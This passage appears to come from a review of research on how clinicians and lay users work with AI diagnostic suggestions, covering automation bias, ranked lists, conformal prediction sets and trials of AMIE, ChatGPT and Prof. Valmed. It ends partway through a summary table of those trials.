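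The lists also made students more confident, even when the correct diagnosis was missing. On a scale from 10 to 100, average confidence was 59 without a list, 73 with a list that included the correct diagnosis and 68 with a list that did not. A student who felt surer of a wrong answer would have less reason to reconsider it.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to over-rely on an automated suggestion. According to *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review, researchers first described it in aviation and later found it in medical decision support. It leads to commission errors, in which a person follows a wrong suggestion, and omission errors, in which a person misses something because the tool did not mention it.

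Suppose the patient with chest pain has a collapsed lung, which isn't on the tool's list. If the doctor accepts pneumonia from the list, she makes a commission error. If she doesn't check for a collapsed lung because the tool didn't suggest it, she makes an omission error. A doctor using a ranked list can easily make both errors with the same patient.

Harada and colleagues use "omission error" to mean a physician's rejection of a correct suggestion. This is relying too little on the tool, the opposite of automation bias, so their omission rate of 15.9% can't be compared with rates from studies that use the standard definition.

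Commission errors, in which every diagnosis a physician wrote down was wrong and came from the program's list, occurred in 14.8% of all cases. The rate was 25.0% for interns, 12.5% for residents (doctors in specialist training) and 9.4% for attending physicians. Even when the program had missed the correct diagnosis, 56% of the diagnoses that physicians wrote down matched its suggestions. Most of this overlap was probably not copying, because the figure was only about 15 percentage points lower for physicians who never saw the list. Doctors and programs often make the same mistake independently because a wrong diagnosis can fit the findings.

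### The position of the right answer

Forensic science provides a direct test of whether rank affects choice. When police find a fingerprint at a crime scene, software searches a database and gives an examiner a ranked list of similar prints. Dror and Wertheim (2011), in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, took 160 crime-scene prints of medium or low quality and made several versions of the list for each, with the true match first, near the top, near the bottom, last or absent. They sent the lists to 23 qualified examiners as part of their normal casework, without telling them it was a study. Each list had 10 or 20 candidates, and the examiners had to compare every candidate with the crime-scene print, for a total of 55,200 comparisons.

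They missed the true match in 27.4% of the comparisons that involved it, either by ruling it out or by calling the result inconclusive. The miss rate was 26.2% when the match was first on the list, 28.3% when it was near the top, 31.3% when it was near the bottom and 26.3% when it was last. These differences could be due to chance, so position had no clear overall effect on misses.

Examiners spent longest on a true match when it was first on the list. When they worked fast, they missed the match more often if it was lower down. This is a correlation, because the examiners chose how long to spend. They may have hurried over lower candidates because they thought a match was less likely, which would be an effect of the ranking, or they may have hurried over prints that were hard to read regardless of rank.

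False identifications, in which the examiner matched the crime-scene print to the wrong person, were concentrated in the first two places on the list. Dror and Wertheim count 49, but 37 of these came from lists on which an examiner had reported more than one match. No list could have more than one true match, and these reports may have been clicking mistakes. Most of the other 12 also came from the top of the list.

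Similarity could still explain this pattern. Dror and Wertheim argue that it can't, because some examiners made false identifications even when the true match was lower on the same list. The researchers moved the true match, but the other candidates near the top were probably still those the software had scored as most similar to the crime-scene print. An examiner could choose one because it looked right, regardless of its rank, and then miss a blurred true match further down, as examiners often did in this study.

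In a second experiment, with new prints, Dror and Wertheim shuffled the candidates so that their scores and places on the list no longer reflected their actual similarity. The odds of missing the true match were then about 1.5 times as high. Widening the gaps between the scores had no clear effect. Together, the two experiments suggest that examiners take some guidance from the software's ordering, mainly when they spend little time on a comparison.

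People can also choose poorly from a short list that they read in full. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, studied a system that checks passport applications for fraud by showing the operator eight existing passport photographs that resemble the applicant. Participants made errors more than 50% of the time with adult faces and more than 60% with children's. Passport officers who used the system in their daily work did no better than students.

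*Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* points out that the software could reliably find a matching person among more than a million, so the staff's choices limited the whole system's accuracy. Because coverage was high and the selection rate was low, better software would have improved the results very little.

The candidates on a ranked list are unusually hard to tell apart because the software has picked them for their resemblance to the target. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* makes a similar point about false matches, which tend to involve people who share noticeable features and are therefore hard for a human to catch. The diseases on a diagnostic list are hard to tell apart for the same reason, since each was chosen because it fits the findings.

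No one seems to have repeated the fingerprint experiment in diagnosis by showing different doctors the same right answer at different ranks. The closest work varied the order in which physicians saw correct and incorrect suggestions. *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging*, a review, reports that these physicians were more likely to accept correct diagnoses than to reject incorrect ones, and that the order made no difference. That result concerns whether earlier suggestions affect trust in later ones, so it doesn't show whether doctors neglect the seventh item on a list.

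### Deliberately wrong suggestions

Researchers can measure automation bias more directly by planting errors in the AI's advice. *Trust or Verify* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan for a randomized trial that did this with doctors in Pakistan, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports the results. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations if they wished. For half the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

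Doctors given flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the other doctors. Their first-choice diagnosis was correct in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the averages include doctors who never looked at the advice.

The averages also include the three cases with sound recommendations. If both groups did equally well on those, doctors given the flawed recommendations still correctly diagnosed about 62% of the cases with errors, and a wrong suggestion lowered accuracy by about 29 percentage points rather than 14.

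The trial compares wrong advice with correct advice and has no group that worked without advice, so part of the gap must come from the benefit of good recommendations rather than the harm of bad ones. A study needs an unaided group to show that a tool's errors make doctors worse than they would be alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations pushed accuracy well below the unaided level.

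*Augmentation or erosion* describes the experiment with the largest effect, in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms (breast X-rays). The radiologists saw a suggested category for each mammogram, which they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Accuracy with a correct suggestion | Accuracy with a wrong suggestion |
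|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These radiologists saw one suggestion at a time. A list might do less damage because it shows there are other possibilities. The radiologists also had to place each image in a graded category, where the boundaries are partly a matter of judgment and a confident suggestion can easily sway the decision. The doctors in Pakistan could check the advice against a whole case history, which may be one reason they resisted it better. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that people defer to an algorithm more when its output is harder to verify.

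Automation bias also affects real patients. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of heart tracings that software had misread as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% of the patients received unnecessary drugs as a result.

### Members of the public with a chatbot

The widest gap between a tool and its users appears in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a University of Oxford study published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK written scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and asked them to decide what kind of care to seek and name the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or any other source they would normally use at home,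 usually an internet search. Four doctors had listed the relevant conditions for each scenario.

When the researchers gave the LLMs the full scenario, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time. In conversations with participants, GPT-4o did so in 65.7% of cases, Llama 3 in 67.0% and Command R+ in 73.2%. But fewer than 34.5% of these participants' final answers included a relevant condition. Participants without an LLM had 1.76 times the odds of naming one. The groups did about equally well at choosing the right level of care.

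If the conditions mentioned in a conversation count as the list, average coverage was about 69%. Assisted accuracy was below 34.5%, so the identity implies that the selection rate can't have been much above 50%, even if nobody recovered a condition that the LLM had failed to mention. Accuracy therefore fell by about 26 percentage points because the LLM didn't mention a relevant condition, and by at least another 34 because participants left out relevant conditions that it had mentioned.

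The first loss came partly from what people left out. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with incomplete information. Users later added more in only seven of these. The LLMs also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

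The second loss more closely resembles choosing from a list. The LLMs mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Participants named an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were relevant, so they did little better than if they had picked from the LLMs' suggestions at random. However, the conditions were scattered through a conversation rather than ranked in a list, so a participant could easily have missed one or taken it for a passing remark.

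Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with LLMs playing patients. These simulated users named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and their scores on each scenario were unrelated to those of real people. A developer who wants to know a tool's selection rate therefore has to test it with people.

The three LLMs were already old when the study appeared. Newer ones would probably ask better questions and mention relevant conditions more often, but Bean and colleagues think it is unclear whether real users would benefit.

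### Which findings apply to doctors

Doctors are likely to select correct suggestions more often than participants in the Oxford study did. The physicians in the Japanese trial included a correct suggestion in their answers 84% of the time. Clinicians using AMIE listed the correct diagnosis 87% as often as AMIE did alone, so their selection rate was at most 87% if AMIE's own lists represent what they could have seen. Both groups could write down several diagnoses, which made it easier to include the correct one than if they had been limited to a single choice. But doctors also know what the diagnoses on a list mean and which findings would count against them, and they are less likely to leave out an important symptom when describing the case.

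Doctors can also suffer the second loss, though. Bean and colleagues cite earlier research in which physicians with an LLM did only slightly better than physicians without one, and both groups did worse than the LLM alone.

Evidence about wrong suggestions applies more directly to diagnosis, because the participants were doctors. Experience reduced the effect in both the Japanese trial and the mammogram experiment, but even the very experienced radiologists lost more than a third of their accuracy. These experiments can't establish how large the effect is in a clinic. The researchers planted errors in half the Pakistani cases and 30% of the later mammograms, and doctors might learn to distrust a tool that was wrong so often. If a tool were rarely wrong, doctors could trust it more and miss its few errors.

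One trial in real consultations found no sign that physicians copied a chatbot's assessments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes from physicians who had help from a chatbot called PreA with notes from those who did not. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, and the diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. This is evidence that physicians did not adopt the chatbot's assessments wholesale, but a comparison of whole groups could miss a few patients whose doctors accepted a wrong suggestion.

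The fingerprint and face studies are the least certain guide to how doctors use a ranked list. Recognising a print or a face is a visual comparison, while a doctor can test a suspected diagnosis by asking a question or ordering a scan. On the other hand, the fingerprint examiners had to compare every candidate on the list. A busy emergency doctor can stop reading after the third diagnosis, so the position of the right answer could matter more for her.

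## Whether several options help more than one answer

The main argument for ranked lists is that people decide better with several options than with one answer. To test this, researchers have to show different people the same tool's output in different forms. Most experiments so far have used members of the public and everyday images or sentences, so they are only early evidence about doctors.

### One answer, ten options or a prediction set

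Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, compared a single answer with two kinds of list. They recruited 600 people in the United States, each to label 16 photographs by choosing from a catalogue of 1,000 labels. A quarter of the participants had no help. The others saw a classifier's top answer with its probability, its top ten answers with probabilities, or a conformal prediction set sorted by confidence but without probabilities. Everyone could search the catalogue for a label the classifier had not suggested.

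Accuracy was 41% without help, 63% with one answer, 64% with ten and 66% with prediction sets, so having help mattered far more than its format. But these averages hide large differences. The researchers had blurred or otherwise damaged 12 of each person's 16 photographs, to see what happens when a classifier meets images unlike those it learned from. For the damaged photographs, accuracy was:

| Damaged photographs | No help | One answer | Ten options | Prediction set |
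|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy for the classifier | – | 89.6% | 85.7% | 79.5% |
| Hard, shorter sets (30 labels on average) | 23.6% | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Hard, longer sets (91 labels on average) | 52.2% | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

The classifier's first answer was right for all the easy photographs, so extra options could only distract people. The first answer was almost always wrong for the hard ones, and people did better on those with prediction sets than with one answer. On these figures, sets beat single answers overall only if more than about a third of the damaged photographs are hard, so their small advantage in the averages depends on the mix of photographs the researchers chose.

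For the hard photographs, the prediction sets contained the correct label 90% of the time, while the ten options contained it 60% of the time in the middle row and 20% in the bottom row. The sets did this by being very long, and in the bottom row people did no better with them than with no help.

In the bottom row, ten mostly wrong options also did more damage than one mostly wrong answer, possibly because people who saw one answer were more likely to search for alternatives. About 60% of them said they had used the catalogue to look for a better match, compared with 23% and 28% of those who saw the longer displays. A single wrong answer may be easier to dismiss than ten, because at least one of the ten is likely to look plausible.

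The best evidence for lists comes from undamaged photographs that the classifier found hard. When sets averaged eight labels, people were 74.2% accurate with sets, 64.5% with ten options and 55.6% with one answer. The difference between sets and one answer is larger than the uncertainty in the estimates. When sets averaged about 51 labels, accuracy with them fell to 52.8%. A doctor with a hard case from the population the tool was built for is in a similar position and would have reason to prefer a short list to a single answer.

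### Fixed and variable lists with the same coverage

A longer list usually has better coverage, so it is hard to tell whether people benefit from the format or the coverage. Cresswell and colleagues therefore matched the coverage of their conformal lists to that of fixed lists of three. They assigned each of 450 people to one of three tasks and gave them a fixed list, a conformal list or no help. The tasks were to recognise an object flashed on screen for 0.22 seconds, name the emotion in a Reddit comment, and say what kind of thing a name in a sentence referred to. Participants knew the coverage but saw no ranking or probabilities.

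People chose more accurately from conformal lists than from fixed lists on all three tasks. On the emotion task, for example, they scored 59.1% with conformal lists and 55.4% with fixed lists. People did clearly better with fixed lists than with no help on only two of the tasks. Neither kind of list made people consistently faster.

The experiment had no group that always saw one answer. But many of the conformal lists had only one option, and these helped people most. So the result is better evidence for varying the number of options than for always showing several. When the researchers lengthened the emotion lists from an average of 2.49 options to 2.77 without changing the target coverage, accuracy fell to 56.9%. At any given list length, people did about as well as before, but fewer lists had just one option.

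On the object task, Cresswell and colleagues also compared a classifier whose first answer was right 61.1% of the time with one that was right 83.3% of the time. The better classifier raised accuracy much more for people given conformal lists, many of which became shorter, than for people always given three options.

Participants seem to have trusted the conformal lists about as much as they should have. They chose an option from the list 95%, 92% and 99% of the time on the three tasks, close to the stated coverage of 94%, 92% and 98%. But they had 20 practice questions and learned the correct answer after every response, while a doctor may not find out for weeks, or ever, whether a diagnosis was right.

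On two of the three tasks, people with lists still did worse than the classifier alone. The classifier's first answer was right for 67.2% of the Reddit comments, about eight percentage points higher than the average accuracy of people with conformal lists.

### Clinicians who see full probabilities

Studies of skin cancer diagnosis have tested a different format, in which clinicians see a probability for every possible diagnosis. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of artificial intelligence versus clinicians* summarises a 2020 experiment by Tschandl and colleagues with 302 participants from 41 countries, most of them dermatologists. The participants' accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77% when they saw these probabilities, but did not improve when they saw only a prediction of whether the lesion was malignant.

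This result favored several options over one answer, but the two displays gave different kinds of information. A doctor who learns only that a lesion is probably malignant still has to work out which cancer it is. A fairer comparison would have shown some participants only the most likely diagnosis, such as "melanoma".

*A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* (2025) supports the finding that probabilities help. In its test, 41 clinicians diagnosed seven kinds of pigmented lesion with and without probabilities from an AI model called PanDerm. With the probabilities, their accuracy rose from 69% to 80% overall and from 69% to 83% for melanoma. Accuracy rose by 17% for the least competent clinicians and by 6% for the most competent.

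But PanDerm alone was right 81% of the time, so clinicians who simply accepted its most likely diagnosis would have done about as well as those who weighed all seven probabilities. The study therefore confirms that clinicians do better with probabilities than with no help, but it does not show whether they do better than they would with one answer. Clinicians can also take in seven probabilities at a glance, which they could not do with a general diagnostic tool that covers hundreds of diseases.

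### Making the person choose from the list

In all these experiments, people could ignore the tool's suggestions. In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) tested a stricter design that requires people to choose from the prediction set. They collected 194,407 answers from 2,751 members of the public, who sorted distorted images into 16 categories. People using the strict version saw only the categories in the set, while those using the lenient version could also select "Other" and choose a category outside it.

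People were more accurate in the strict version at every coverage level that gave competitive results. They were right 76.0% of the time without help, and the classifier was right 84.8%.

The strict design requires people to choose from the set because this gives the developer more control. The tool then rules out the correct answer only when the set omits it, and the developer decides in advance how often that happens. If people can choose an answer outside the set, their accuracy also depends on knowing when to do so.

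De Toni, Okati and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets*, explain why people did worse with the lenient version, which let them choose answers outside the set. They gave the correct answer when it was missing from the set less often than they gave a wrong answer when the correct one was in the set. This comparison does not quite prove the explanation, because some of those wrong answers must have come from within the set, and the strict version, which only allows answers from the set, would not prevent them. The strict version does better only if it saves more correct answers when the set contains them than it loses when the set does not.

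Suppose a list includes the correct diagnosis for 90 of 100 patients. A doctor who can also choose diagnoses that aren't on the list gets 66 of those 90 patients right, and 3 of the other 10, for a total of 69. If she must choose from the list, she gets 72 of the 90 right and none of the others, so the restriction helps. But if she could correctly diagnose 7 of the other 10 without the restriction, her total would be 73, and she would do better without it.

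The restriction also changes which coverage level is best, because a longer set leaves out the correct answer less often but is harder to choose from. With 120 calibration images, there are at most 120 different thresholds to compare. To avoid testing each one separately, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez assume that someone who picks the correct answer from a set would also pick it from any smaller set that contained it, and that someone who misses it would also miss it in a larger set.

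Each response provides information about many thresholds. If a person chooses correctly from a set of five, the method assumes they would also have chosen correctly from fewer of those options, as long as the answer was still included. It therefore records a success for every stricter threshold that would have kept the answer and a failure for every one that would have dropped it. By starting with the middle threshold and repeating the process on those that remain, it can score all 120 thresholds with about seven responses. Nobody can check the assumption directly, because it concerns what the same person would have done with a different set. On average, though, people were more accurate with smaller sets unless the images were very easy.

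### The disease that is not on the list

If the patient with chest pain has a collapsed lung and the list omits it, the strict design prevents the doctor from giving the correct diagnosis, even if the collapsed lung is visible on an X-ray. This was less of a problem in the image experiment, because the correct answer was always one of the 16 categories and the classifier could in principle suggest any of them.

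In the Japanese trial, physicians with lists were right 57.4% of the time. A rule requiring them to choose from the lists would have capped their accuracy at 50%, because only half the lists included the correct diagnosis. The researchers chose that proportion deliberately, but AMIE's lists also missed the correct diagnosis in about 41% of its difficult cases.

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez compare their design to aircraft systems that prevent a pilot from taking certain actions. Those systems respond to measured flight conditions, whereas a prediction set excludes a disease because a model gave it a low probability. If no one gave the model the most important finding, the set may wrongly exclude a disease, and only the doctor can correct that mistake.

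*No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) reports that Straitouri and colleagues later studied part of this concern, the trade-off between accuracy and counterfactual harm. This harm occurs when a person using the system gets a case wrong that they would have got right alone. A strict design could raise average accuracy and still cause these errors for some patients.

In *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts*, Paat and Shen (2025) use prediction sets to decide which of several experts' answers to count in each case. They tested this in a simulation based on people's labels for everyday images. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez acknowledge that the strict design still needs testing with specialists such as doctors, which would be expensive. Their own study, which included no specialists, cost £7,150.

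Current evidence supports requiring users to choose from a list only when the possible answers are few and known in advance, and the list nearly always includes the right one. General diagnosis does not meet those conditions.

### Why a conformal list may not be the best list for a person

Conformal prediction builds its list from the top of the tool's ranking and does not account for which diseases the doctor tends to confuse. De Toni and colleagues show that it may therefore be unable to produce the list that gives the highest accuracy.

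Their example has three numbered labels, which here become diseases. The tool correctly gives pneumonia a 40% probability, embolism 35% and strain 25%. The doctor is bad at recognising pneumonia, and when a patient has it, she is equally likely to choose any disease on the list. She never confuses embolism with strain, but if pneumonia is also on the list, she wrongly chooses it for 40% of patients with either. If she must choose from the list, her accuracy is:

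| List | Can conformal prediction produce it? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | Yes | 40% |
| Pneumonia, embolism | Yes | 41% |
| Pneumonia, embolism, strain | Yes | 49% |
| Embolism, strain | No | 60% |

The last list gives the highest average accuracy, 60%, because it removes the disease the doctor can't recognise and leaves two she can always tell apart. However, with this list she misdiagnoses every patient who has pneumonia, the most common of the three diseases. This may be acceptable for labelling photographs, but it would be hard to defend in medicine, which is another reason not to choose lists by average accuracy alone.

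Finding the best list is also very difficult. Three diseases can form only eight lists, including the empty one, but the number doubles with each added disease. De Toni and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, which means no known method can solve every case in a reasonable time once there are many diseases. They also prove that guaranteeing a useful approximation is just as hard.

Their alternative is a greedy method that starts with an empty list and repeatedly adds whichever disease gives the list the highest estimated accuracy. To estimate a list's accuracy, it multiplies the tool's probability for each disease on the list by the chance that the doctor would choose that disease if it were correct, then adds up the results. It builds a list first with only the most probable disease available, then with the top two, and so on, and keeps the list with the highest estimate.

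By its own estimate of accuracy, the greedy method always does at least as well as conformal prediction with the usual scores. In simulations, it often did better and came close to the best possible list. In the example, however, it would return all three diseases and score 49%, the same as conformal prediction. A one-disease list has an estimated accuracy equal to that disease's probability, so the method always adds the most probable disease first and never evaluates the list of embolism and strain. It therefore can't leave out the tool's leading diagnosis, although the mathematically best list did.

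The method requires data on how often the doctor mistakes each disease for each of the others when she works alone. For 500 diseases, that is about 250,000 rates, and most doctors will never see some of the diseases. De Toni and colleagues tested the method only in simulations, some of which used records of real people's choices.

### What a bare list leaves out

Hullman and colleagues raise a more basic objection to conformal lists. A list without ranks or probabilities doesn't show which options are more credible, so the person has to invent a strategy for choosing between them. They argue that no single strategy is best, even for someone who has no information beyond what the tool uses.

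Researchers describe two broad ways people use a list. Some form their own judgment and then check whether the list includes it. Others consider mainly the options on the list. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, about 23% of the people given prediction sets said they started from their own idea, and about 39% said they looked at the set first and then judged its suggestions.

Verification can go wrong if a doctor misunderstands coverage. Suppose she thinks the patient with chest pain has a 50% chance of embolism, a 33% chance of pneumonia and a 17% chance of strain. A tool with 95% coverage then lists only pneumonia and strain. If she concludes that the patient has a 95% chance of having one of those two, her estimate for embolism drops to 5%, while pneumonia rises to 63% and strain to 32%. But the tool may miss embolism far more often than 5% of the time.

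A doctor who considers only the diagnoses on the list might treat them all as equally likely. If the list contained pneumonia and embolism, she would then give each 50%, whether the tool's figures were 53% and 30% or 78% and 5%.

The doctor could also choose the action whose worst possible outcome is least harmful. Hullman and colleagues cite a proof by Kiyani and colleagues that this is the best strategy for a cautious person who knows only the list and its coverage. Suppose again that a missed embolism does 40 units of harm and missed pneumonia does 10, and that the doctor can act on only one of them at first. Acting on pneumonia risks 40 units of harm and acting on embolism risks only 10, so she acts on embolism.

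That is sensible for a patient with a 53% chance of pneumonia and a 30% chance of embolism, because weighting each harm by its probability also favors acting on embolism. If the chances were 78% and 5%, acting on pneumonia would do less harm on average, 2 units compared with 7.8 for acting on embolism. A list without probabilities is the same for both patients, so the cautious doctor would act on embolism in both cases.

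Some medical uses of a list depend less on which option is most likely than on whether the list includes a particular disease. Hullman and colleagues cite interviews in which clinicians described using prediction sets to rule out conditions that would make a treatment risky, or to identify patients who should stay in hospital because a critical condition was on their list. For these uses, the clinician needs to know the coverage for the disease in question rather than the overall coverage.

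### Whether a ranking or probabilities fill the gap

Ranking the list would not answer this objection, because both patients just described would get the same order but need different decisions.

Probabilities would distinguish them, and there is some evidence that people use probabilities when they are shown. On the easy damaged photographs, the ten options and the prediction sets always contained the correct label, and both displays were sorted by confidence. People scored 85.7% with the ten options, which had probabilities, and 79.5% with the sets, which did not. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the probabilities may have helped people find the correct label. But half of these sets were long, with 28 labels on average, so length could also explain the difference.

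Probabilities can also give people false confidence. The ten options had probabilities even for the hard damaged photographs, which the classifier usually got wrong. In one group, people did much worse with these options than with no help. LLMs could cause the same problem because the percentages they give are often badly calibrated. Lists can help without ranks or probabilities, as they did in the experiment by Cresswell and colleagues.

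Even calibrated probabilities are enough only if the doctor has no information that the tool lacks. Hullman and colleagues point out that the best decisions should then come from automation, and an organisation might keep a person involved only for reasons such as liability. If the doctor does have extra information, the tool's probabilities are no longer the right ones for her decision, because they are calibrated for patients described only by the findings the tool received.

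Suppose the tool puts pneumonia at 53.2%, embolism at 29.8% and strain at 17.0%, and the doctor then learns that the patient recently took a long flight. Assume that 20% of embolism patients have recently taken a long flight, compared with 5% of the others, and that the flight has no connection with the findings already entered. Bayes' rule then raises embolism to 63% and lowers pneumonia to 28%. A doctor who relied on the tool's original percentages would still put pneumonia first.

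But she could make this correction only because she had the percentages. With a bare list of the three diseases, she would know that the flight made embolism more likely, but not whether it was now more likely than pneumonia. Few doctors will do the calculation at the bedside, and one who didn't know that the tool had already taken the flight into account could count it twice. Probabilities therefore help most when they are calibrated and the doctor can see which findings went into them.

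## What trials with clinicians found

Researchers have usually tested whether doctors diagnose better with a tool than without one, rather than which format is best. The results range from a clear gain to none.

### How much AMIE added

McDuff and colleagues recruited 20 US specialists in internal medicine, with an average of 11.5 years' experience, and sorted them into ten pairs of similar seniority. Each pair worked through about 30 of the 302 cases. For each case, each doctor first listed three to ten diagnoses unaided. One doctor, chosen at random for each case, then revised their list with search engines and reference works. The other revised theirs with AMIE and could also use search. Specialists graded the lists without knowing which aid each doctor had used.

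Doctors using AMIE saw the text of the case and a suggested opening question, which asked for the ten most likely diagnoses and the reasons for them. They could then ask whatever else they liked, but the researchers warned them not to ask about findings that the case did not mention, because a pilot had shown that such questions could lead AMIE to produce made-up laboratory values or scan results. The trial therefore measured the combined value of the list and the conversation, and cannot show how much each contributed.

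| | Search | AMIE plus search |
|---|---|---|
| Top-10 accuracy, unaided | 36.1% | 31.1% |
| Cases where the doctor added the correct diagnosis | 37 | 73 |
| Cases where the doctor dropped it | 12 | 11 |
| Top-10 accuracy, with the aid | 44.4% | 51.7% |
| Net gain, in percentage points | 8.3 | 20.5 |

The AMIE group's score rose from about 31.1% to 51.7%, a larger gain than the paper's summary implies. The summary compares 51.7% with 36.1% for doctors without AMIE, but the numbers of added and dropped diagnoses show that 36.1% was the search group's starting score.

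AMIE's advantage over search was 7.3 percentage points in final scores and 12.2 in gains from the starting scores. Both groups had the same cases, so the difference in starting scores was probably luck, and the group that started lower had more diagnoses left to find. The true advantage may well be between the two figures.

All of that advantage came from doctors adding the correct diagnosis to lists that lacked it. Doctors with AMIE did so for 35% of those lists, compared with 19% for doctors with search. Both groups dropped the correct diagnosis from lists that had it at similar rates, about 12% with AMIE and 11% with search.

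Longer lists may explain part of the gain. Doctors wrote an average of 7.6 diagnoses with AMIE, 6.9 with search and 6.4 unaided. Their first choices improved much less, and were correct in 25.2% of cases with AMIE and 24.3% with search. If these results carried over to the patient with chest pain, her doctor would be more likely to list pulmonary embolism with AMIE than with a search engine, but hardly more likely to put it first.

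Both groups took about seven minutes to revise each list. Using AMIE would take longer in practice, because a working doctor would have to write the case text that the researchers had already loaded.

### Trials in which doctors gained little

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) describes an early trial of ChatGPT, run in late 2023 with GPT-4. Fifty US physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half could use ChatGPT as well as their usual resources, and half had only the usual resources. The cases came from real patients and had never been published, so they could not have been in GPT-4's training data.

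For each case, the physicians wrote down three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final choice and up to three next steps. Graders gave points for every part to produce the main score. The median score was 76% with ChatGPT and 74% without it. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8. ChatGPT alone scored 92%.

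The second trial used Prof. Valmed, an LLM built for medical use that received the EU's CE mark in March 2025. Johannes Knitza and colleagues tested it with 82 physicians in Germany and Norway, about a quarter of them rheumatologists, according to MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026). Each physician diagnosed three patients from published case reports, all with uncommon inflammatory diseases. The control group could use any resource except an LLM, according to a copy of the trial's registry entry on Syfrah.

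The physicians' first choice was correct in 33.3% of cases with Prof. Valmed and 35.0% without it. Prof. Valmed alone was also right 33.3% of the time. The physicians' three diagnoses included the correct one in 49.2% of cases with the tool and 39.2% without it, but that difference could be due to chance. Physicians took an average of 94 seconds per case with the tool and 206 without it.

They were also too confident. Before they used Prof. Valmed, physicians in that group gave their diagnoses an average confidence of 39% and were right 22% of the time. Afterwards, their confidence was 57% and their accuracy 33%, so confidence rose more than accuracy. The results come from a preprint that had not been peer reviewed when MedPage Today reported them in September 2026. Because the study used only three cases, the results also depend heavily on which diseases the researchers chose.

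Small trials like these can easily miss a modest benefit. *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy*, a meta-analysis by Feuerriegel, combined 15 studies with 498 physicians and found that LLMs improved diagnostic accuracy by an average of 0.20 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.12 to 0.29). Goh and colleagues assumed a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points when they planned their trial, so an average-sized benefit would have been about 3 points, but they had recruited only enough physicians to detect a difference of 8.

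### Students who did better than the tool

Knitza's group in Marburg also ran a trial in which people outperformed their tool. Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, gave 68 medical students three written cases. Half the students first diagnosed each case with ordinary resources and then used ChatGPT-4o. A standard prompt told the model to list five diagnoses, each with a likelihood and a brief explanation, and the students could then ask follow-up questions. The list makes this trial a closer test of a ranked-suggestion tool than the AMIE trial.

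Students with ChatGPT chose the correct diagnosis in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for the control group and 71.6% for ChatGPT alone. One of the three patients had rheumatoid arthritis, and the published totals show how different that case was from the other two, which were lupus and an inflammation of the blood vessels called granulomatosis with polyangiitis:

| First choice correct | Students without ChatGPT | ChatGPT alone | Students with ChatGPT |
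|---|---|---|---|
| Rheumatoid arthritis | 55.9% | 17.6% | 52.9% |
| The other two cases, combined | 20.6% | 98.5% | 89.7% |
| All three cases | 32.4% | 71.6% | 77.5% |

The students beat ChatGPT only on the rheumatoid arthritis case, which was also the case where consulting it made them less accurate. Before they consulted it, 73.5% had the right answer. ChatGPT usually ranked juvenile idiopathic arthritis first, but this childhood disease did not fit because the patient was 20 and had been ill for only four months. Only one student had chosen that disease beforehand, but 38.2% chose it afterwards. Two students asked ChatGPT about the age limit for the disease and kept their original, correct diagnosis.

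ChatGPT's first suggestion was correct in 71.6% of cases, and its full list of five included the correct diagnosis in 72.5%, so the other four suggestions added almost nothing. When the first suggestion was wrong, students therefore had to find the answer from their own knowledge or another source, which they did in about 14 of 29 cases. When the first suggestion was right, their final diagnosis was correct in 65 of 73 cases.

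The size of the benefit may not carry over to practice. Nobody in the control group recognised granulomatosis with polyangiitis, so there was a lot of room for the model to help. The cases came from public teaching material and may have been in the model's training data. Students with ChatGPT also spent longer on each case, 505 seconds compared with 287, partly because they had to diagnose it twice.

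### Tool strength, user skill and task

The four trials used different measures, so the figures below are comparable only within a row:

| Trial and measure | People without the tool | Tool alone | People with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMIE, top-10 accuracy | 44.4% (with search) | 59.1% | 51.7% |
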